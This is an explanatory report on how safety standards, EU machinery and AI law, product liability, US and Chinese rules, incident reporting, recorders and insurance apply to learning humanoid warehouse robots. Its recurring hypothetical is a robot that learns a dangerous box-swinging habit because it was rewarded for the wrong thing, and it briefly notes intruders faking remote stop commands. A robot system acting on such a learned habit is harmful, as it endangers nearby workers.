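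The maker should digitally sign each update with a secret key, and the robot should refuse any software whose signature doesn't match. The maker should keep the key off the internet and require two people to approve its use. The robot should also refuse old versions with known faults, unless the maker has signed a specific instruction to go back to one. A signature proves only who released an update and that nobody has altered it since. The faulty school-bus release came from Waymo itself, so a signature check would have accepted it.

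A person beside the robot needs a way to stop it that works offline. A button on the robot and another on the wall of the aisle should trigger the fallback controller directly, without a password, a cloud server or the warehouse's wireless network. Remote stop commands do need authentication, because an intruder who could send false ones might block the exits by making a whole fleet kneel in front of them. The installer should test the local buttons with the network disconnected and repeat the test after every update.

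## Meeting standards and the law

Before selling the warehouse robot in the European Union, its maker has to declare that it meets the safety requirements for machinery and attach the CE mark. For most machines, the maker can declare this on its own authority. If the machine follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Nobody has yet finished such a standard for robots that have to balance.

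### Which standard fits a walking robot

ISO 10218:2025 is a useful guide for the arms and for security, although its part for robot makers excludes applications with mobile platforms. When the testing company SGS assessed a robot arm against the new edition's cybersecurity requirements, its checks included access control and secure software updates. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks, which normally stay upright without power.

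The standard that would fit is ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that could become unstable without power. In June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under review by national standards bodies. It still has to go through a public enquiry and usually a final vote. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, says in ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it and aim to publish it around May 2028. They defined its scope by whether a robot needs to balance, partly because the industry could not easily agree on what a humanoid is.

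The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would apply to the warehouse but not to a shop or a home. The draft also leaves out hazards from dangerous loads such as acids, so it would not cover the danger from an open drum of corrosive cleaner that a robot picks up. A second part, on installing these robots, will follow. Until then, the maker would have a standard for building the robot, but the warehouse would have no matching one for laying out the aisle.

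Publication alone won't give makers the legal presumption either. Work on a European version began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*. Serbia's standards body, ISS, links that version to the EU's machinery law in *prSRPS EN ISO 25785-1:2026* (2026) but does not list it as harmonised.

A robot for homes or shops falls under ISO 13482, the standard for service robots. Critics often fault the 2014 edition for requiring makers to keep contact forces acceptable without setting limits, and for leaving the test methods to a separate technical report. In 2021 the researchers Pericle Salvini, Diego Paez-Granados and Aude Billard added that it lacks requirements to protect passers-by in public places, where robots meet crowds and people who misbehave.

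ISO registered a revised ISO 13482 for final approval in July 2025, according to *ISO/FDIS 13482*, a page from DPS, Albania's standards body. ISO still listed it at that stage in June 2026, although Intertek already advertises a webinar on an "updated EN ISO 13482:2026" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. The revision takes account of physical contact between people and robots and adds information on functional safety, so it may answer part of the criticism.

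| Standard | What it covers | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218, parts 1 and 2 | Industrial robots, mainly fixed arms | Published in 2025 |
| ISO 3691-4 | Driverless industrial trucks | Published |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots in homes and businesses | 2014 edition, with a revision at or past final approval |
| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industrial workplaces | Committee draft in June |
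| ISO 25874 | Requirements shared by industrial and service robots | Working draft |
| ISO 26264-1 | Datasets for humanoid robots | Committee draft since June |

The last of these is important for robots that learn. It will set requirements for a dataset's quality, security and privacy from planning to disposal, according to DPS's *Humanoid robot datasets*. But a robot trained on good data can still learn a bad habit if it is rewarded for the wrong thing.

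According to The Robot Report, the IEEE study group behind Prather and Keller's report had more than 60 members and identified a need for an agreed classification of humanoids, measurable tests of stability, and guidelines for how robots and people interact. The classification would help the maker with its first task, finding out which standards apply. Prather also argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that existing standards overlook untrained users, a group that includes the warehouse's cleaner.

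Sárosi (2025) reviewed 121 studies in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with standards or cybersecurity. This imbalance may partly explain why committees have so little tested material to draw on.

### What European law requires of a learning robot

The European Union's machinery regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Shops and distributors may keep selling machines that lawfully reached the market under the old rules before that date.

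Annex III of the regulation, which lists the safety requirements, starts with the risk assessment. The maker must include hazards it can foresee at the time of sale from the "intended evolution" of the robot's self-evolving behaviour, so it has to work out in advance what the robot might learn. For example, if it expects the robot to find faster ways of moving boxes, it will have trouble arguing later that nobody could have foreseen a box swinging over the aisle.

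Section 1.2.1 covers control systems. Besides banning hazardous changes to settings and rules, it has special requirements for machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying levels of autonomy:

- the control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space
- the machine must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of its software-based safety systems, and those data must remain available for a year
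- it must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe

How well the first requirement protects people depends on how narrowly the maker defines the robot's task and movement space. The swinging habit breaks the law on the first night if that space is the rack and a strip of floor in front of it. If the space is the whole aisle, the habit complies with this requirement, though it may break others. A robot that takes spoken instructions is a harder case, because "tidy up that end" barely defines a task.

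Storing the records is easy. A safety filter that checks commands 50 times a second for 20 hours a day makes about 1.3 billion checks a year. At 100 bytes each, they take up about 130 GB, which fits on an inexpensive drive. But the requirement covers only the safety systems' decisions, so the record might show that the filter let a swing through without showing why the policy proposed it. The regulation requires the record exclusively so that the maker can demonstrate compliance when an authority asks, and the clause gives an injured cleaner no right to see the data.

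A separate rule requires a log of each version of the safety software, and the log must remain available for five years after that version is uploaded. This rule doesn't cover a policy unless the maker classifies it as safety software. The machine must still collect evidence of any change to its installed software, but the regulation doesn't explicitly require that evidence to include a copy of the old policy.

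Correcting a neural network "at all times" is harder than correcting an ordinary program, because nobody can delete a single learned behavior from its weights. In practice, the maker would have to restore an earlier version or tighten a limit outside the network.

The regulation also restricts remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines. The supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and state. They may do so only when they can see the machine's working area, directly or by camera, and its protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate when the supervisory function is off.

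A strict reading of these rules excludes much of the advice that driverless-taxi staff give. If the warehouse robot asks which of two bays to use, the supervisor's answer is not an order to stop, start or move to safety. The maker could reply that answering a question isn't giving an order, or that the regulation requires a supervisory function only "where relevant". The regulation doesn't settle the point. Under the regulation, surveillance need not be permanent, so one person may cover several robots. But designers must also avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which counts against having someone watch ten quiet aisles all night.

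An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed zone, or carry devices that detect people, animals and obstacles, or both. A robot in an open aisle needs the detectors. If the detectors use machine learning, the maker may have to call in an outside assessor.

### Does a frozen neural network count as self-evolving?

Annex I of the regulation lists six categories of product that always need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a member state. Two of the categories concern "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions", one for safety components sold separately and the other for systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the notified body assesses only that system, not the rest of the robot.

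The regulation doesn't define self-evolving behaviour. The testing company Intertek (2025) argues that the term covers any trained model, even one that stopped learning before sale, because the behaviour evolved during training and appears during operation. Intertek sells assessments, so it would gain work from this reading, but the argument has merit. Regulators worry about machine learning largely because nobody can fully predict what a trained network will do, and freezing the network doesn't make it easier to predict.

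The regulation's criteria for the list also support the broad reading. They include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty about how to assess the risks of new technologies. Both apply to a frozen network that detects people.

The wording favours the narrow reading. If every trained model counted, the words "self-evolving" would add nothing to "using machine learning approaches". The risk assessment clause also treats evolution as happening during the machine's life, and section 1.2.1 refers to a "learning phase". Both passages make most sense for a machine that changes after delivery.

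The table shows which parts of the warehouse robot would need outside assessment as self-evolving systems under each reading.

| Part | If only continued learning counts | If any trained model counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fallback controller without machine learning | No | No |
| Person detector, frozen before sale | No | Yes |
| Person detector that retrains itself on the robot | Yes | Yes |
| Walking policy, frozen before sale | No | Only if walking is a safety function |
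| Walking policy that keeps learning | Only if walking is a safety function | Only if walking is a safety function |

The most common commercial arrangement, in which a maker trains updates on data from its fleet, falls between the two readings. The robot's behaviour changes, but people at the company make each change, so the maker could argue that the robot is not *self*-evolving. On that view, the narrow reading would exempt nearly every humanoid now on sale and apply mainly to robots still in laboratories.

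The narrow reading seems to fit the wording better, but the broad one seems to fit its purpose better. Until the EU's courts or the European Commission settles the matter, a cautious maker should have a person detector built with machine learning assessed, even if the detector no longer learns. The maker may end up paying for an assessment it didn't need, but if it skips the assessment and the broad reading proves right, authorities could order its robots off the market.

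### Moving machinery out of the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on makers of "high-risk" systems, who have to manage risks, check training data, keep logs and provide for human oversight. An AI safety component is high-risk if the product containing it needs third-party assessment under the law for that type of product. The maker of a robot that uses machine learning to detect people could therefore have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the machinery regulation.

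Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, only a few provisions of the AI Act now apply directly to high-risk AI in machinery, including those on classification and real-world testing. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to Annex III of the machinery regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents.

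Industry supports the change, arguing that machine makers should have one set of rules to follow. Makers already assess risks, keep technical files and deal with notified bodies, and they could have to do much of this twice if a second law covered the same detector. According to the preamble, the two laws "might lead to overlaps" and the machinery sector needs a simpler framework. Until there are machinery standards for AI, makers can still follow the AI Act's harmonised standards and receive the same legal presumption.

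Critics can find support in another passage of the same preamble, which says that the AI Act deals with risks specific to AI, such as unpredictable model behaviour, and complements product laws without duplicating them. The passage adds that companies can already include the AI checks in their existing procedures. If that is true, overlap was a weak reason for treating machinery differently from other products.

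The change also gives the Commission control over the details, because Parliament and the member states can reject its requirements but can't amend them. They have two months to object, so unless both agree sooner, the Commission needs to adopt the requirements by about the start of June 2028 to meet the deadline. The change shouldn't reduce protection before the deadline, because the same regulation postponed the AI Act's own rules for high-risk AI in products to 2 August 2028. If the Commission is late, though, the only AI-specific rules for learned safety systems in machinery will be those already in Annex III.

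Some duties will also be awkward to transfer to Annex III, which contains requirements for designing and building machines. For example, a company reports an injury years after the machine leaves the factory, so the Commission will have to find a way to include that duty.

### Is walking a safety function?

A policy that keeps learning needs outside assessment only if it ensures a safety function. The maker might argue that the walking policy only moves boxes, while the scanner and the fallback controller prevent injury. If authorities accept this, the maker can do its own assessment of the walking policy, even though that policy also keeps the 70 kg robot from falling on someone.

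The new definition for the AI Act appears to help the maker. Under Regulation 2026/1744, a component fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Recital 7, part of the preamble, says the provider determines this purpose. The recital also excludes systems meant solely for automation, convenience or better performance.

There are good reasons to think this doesn't carry over to machinery law. The new wording applies only "for the purposes of this definition", and that definition belongs to the AI Act. The machinery regulation has its own definition, which lawmakers did not change when they amended three other articles of that regulation. A recital can help a court interpret a law but isn't binding.

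The AI Act's definition of a safety component also includes any component whose failure endangers people's health and safety, whatever its purpose, so a robot's walking policy easily qualifies.

However, the machinery regulation's definition also refers to purpose. A safety function must serve a protective measure "designed to" eliminate or reduce a risk, so a function doesn't qualify just because its failure would be dangerous. Authorities may also prefer to give such similar terms the same meaning in both laws.

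Whether a component is high-risk under the AI Act also depends on machinery law. A component is high-risk only if the product needs third-party assessment, and machinery law requires that assessment for machine learning only if the machine learning ensures a safety function. A walking policy could therefore be a safety component under the AI Act's second branch and still not be high-risk. The requirements due in 2028 cover only high-risk systems, so they would not apply to a policy that doesn't need assessment by a notified body.

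The maker's own risk assessment may be the best guide to whether the policy ensures a safety function. Falling is a listed hazard for the warehouse robot. If the maker relies on the policy to prevent falls by keeping the robot balanced, then balancing is a protective measure and the policy ensures a safety function. The same is true if the policy has to lower the robot to its knees after a stop command. If a separate fixed controller does that instead, and the maker keeps people far enough away that a falling robot can't hit them, the claim that the policy only performs the robot's tasks is more convincing. Keeping people that far away would be hard in a narrow aisle.

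The law thus gives makers a good reason to build simple fallback controllers without machine learning, but also a reason to describe a dangerous policy as a productivity feature. Authorities can demand the technical documents and compare the description with the risk assessment, and they should do so for any robot that can fall on people. The whole robot still has to meet Annex III however the maker describes the policy, but without a notified body the maker would assess compliance itself.

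### Who answers for what the robot learned

A company that changes a machine after sale can legally become its manufacturer. Under the machinery regulation, this happens when the change is a "substantial modification". The original maker must not have foreseen or planned the change, and it must create a new hazard or increase a risk. It must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2025) notes that people who modify machinery will therefore have to assess the risks.

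Suppose the warehouse hires a software firm to retrain the robot to carry boxes above its head, a use the maker never planned. If the aisle now needs a light curtain wired into the robot's safety controller, the firm has probably made a substantial modification and has to assess the changed robot as a manufacturer would. If a painted line on the floor is enough protection, the firm probably hasn't made one, even though the robot has become somewhat more dangerous.

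The swinging habit is different because no person chose it. If the maker planned for the robot to improve how it moves boxes, the habit is arguably part of that plan and the maker remains responsible. If the maker says it did not plan for such improvement, it has to explain why its robot could learn the habit.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. When deciding whether a product was defective, a court must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that the behaviour causes.

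The date could matter greatly to the cleaner. Under the old directive, from 1985, a maker can escape liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. A habit the robot learned six months later would seem to fit this defence well. Under the new directive, the defence fails if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the maker's control. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a maker that can still send the robot new software will find it hard to blame what the robot learned in the warehouse.

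The new directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant records, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link that is likely but excessively difficult to prove because of technical complexity. This should matter for neural networks, because the cleaner could hardly show which weights caused the swing.

In most countries the maker can still argue in its defence that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. That argument would be hard to make about the swinging habit, because comparing the paths of the boxes before and after each update would have revealed it. Under the directive, a business can't claim compensation for damage to property used only for work, so the warehouse would have to rely on its contract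 to recover the cost of a broken rack.

### The United States

OSHA has no standard specifically for robots. It relies on general rules, such as those on machine guarding and locking out power during repairs, and on the general duty clause of the law that created it. That clause requires employers to keep workplaces free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

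The clause applies to the warehouse as an employer, not to the robot's maker. To use it, OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. OSHA could easily show that falling robots are a recognised hazard, since makers warn about them. If nobody had noticed the swinging habit, OSHA might have to argue that the industry recognises learned changes in general as a hazard. Voluntary standards can help prove recognition, so ISO 25785-1 could affect American enforcement even though no law would require anyone to follow it.

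American makers mostly follow voluntary standards because customers, insurers and courts expect them to. The American version of ISO 10218 is R15.06, and the safety organisation UL publishes UL 3300 for service robots. In Franklin's view, standards are not law, but companies have little choice once customers or regulators ask for certification.

The American approach lets a company put a new kind of robot to work without waiting for an assessor, so authorities often examine the machine only after someone has been hurt. In 2025 the maximum OSHA fine for a single serious violation was $16,550, probably less than the price of the robot. The threat of a lawsuit probably influences the maker more, but product liability law varies by state and often depends on whether the defect existed at the time of sale.

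### China

According to 24 Chasa's *КМГ*, China presented its first national system of standards for humanoid robots early in 2026, and more than 120 research institutions, companies and industrial users helped develop it. The system has six parts, including one on safety and ethics and one on training and deploying models.

In August, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) proposed writing at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The draft includes a way to grade robots' abilities and common rules for giving each robot a unique identity code.

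The most important step for safety came in December, when MIIT's *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026) proposed nine mandatory national standards and gave the public seven days to comment on the plan. ABC Color's *China prepara límites al "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* (2026) reports that the standards will cover electrical and mechanical safety, chargers, sensitive data, and systems for recording and managing robots. If the drafters meet their 18-month deadline, the Chinese standards will be ready in mid-2028, at about the same time as ISO 25785-1 and the EU's new AI requirements.

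Chinese law forbids companies to make, import or sell products that don't meet mandatory standards. One of the nine is on ethics and would require each robot to have a unique, tamper-proof identifier, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). China expects to produce more than 100,000 humanoids in 2026, so being able to tell them apart will be useful after an accident. The EU already requires machines to be marked with their serial number if they have one, but the number doesn't have to be tamper-proof.

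An identity code shows which robot hit someone, but not which policy and memory it had at that moment.

The same proposal would require that robots' data be deleted within set time limits, and that all of a robot's data be erased when it is scrapped. This protects people the robot has filmed, but it could also destroy evidence of a habit the robot had learned. The standard should make an exception for records of injuries and near misses, with faces and voices removed where possible.

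Chinese export controls may also affect buyers abroad. From 29 December, exporters will need licences for certain legged robots, and the controls cover specified joints and software. If the controls cover a safety update, a warehouse operator abroad might have to wait for it.

### Reports, recorders and insurance

Authorities can't learn much from accidents that nobody reports. American employers must tell OSHA about a work-related death within eight hours, and about an amputation, the loss of an eye or a stay in hospital within 24 hours. These rules don't cover near misses such as the punched refrigerator described in Gruendel's lawsuit. European machine makers must inform authorities immediately when they have reason to believe that a machine breaks the rules and presents a risk, but a company may not recognise a single odd movement as a breach or a risk.

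The AI Act's rules on serious incidents are stricter. A provider must report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten if somebody has died. The Commission must reflect these rules in the machinery requirements due in 2028, though only for high-risk AI. If walking doesn't count as a safety function, the reporting rules might not cover a fall that the walking policy causes.

A better rule would base reporting on what happened, not on which component was at fault. Makers could report every unplanned contact with a person, every fall near a person and every time a filter had to relax a rule protecting people. A fleet might produce thousands of reports, so authorities would need them in a common electronic format. They would also need the robots' working hours to calculate incident rates. Companies might hide near misses if each one led to a fine. Aviation has dealt with this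 by protecting people who report honest mistakes, and robot regulators could do the same.

Investigators also need to know what the robot was doing. In 2017 the researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on flight recorders, that would record sensor readings and internal decisions. The European Parliament asked for something similar in a resolution the same year. New cars in the EU already have recorders that save data from about the last five seconds before a crash.

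A five-second recording would show the box swinging into the cleaner, but not that the robot had learned to swing it over the previous week. A recorder for a learning robot should therefore keep both a short, detailed record from just before each contact or fall, including what the cameras detected, and a longer history of updates, rewards and changes in movement. The recorder should be separate from the computer that runs the policy, protected from alteration, and fitted with its own small battery in case the robot loses power. An independent investigator should be able to read it without the maker's cooperation.

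The Parliament's 2017 resolution also suggested compulsory insurance for robots and a fund for victims whom insurance doesn't cover. This would guarantee the cleaner some money even if the maker went bankrupt. Insurers could also encourage good safeguards by charging less for robots with fixed limits and independent stop controls.

Insurers first need to know how often robots hurt people. Suppose a serious injury costs €500,000 and a robot works 7,300 hours a year. If such injuries happen once every ten million hours, the expected cost is €365 per robot a year. If the only evidence is one week without an injury in a fleet of 1,000, the rate could be as high as 3 in 140,000 hours, which would cost about €78,000 per robot a year. After each weekly software update, the insurer would face that uncertainty again unless it could count some of the robots' earlier record. One bad update could also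 lead to claims from many warehouses in the same week, so an insurer would probably limit how many robots running the same software it covered.
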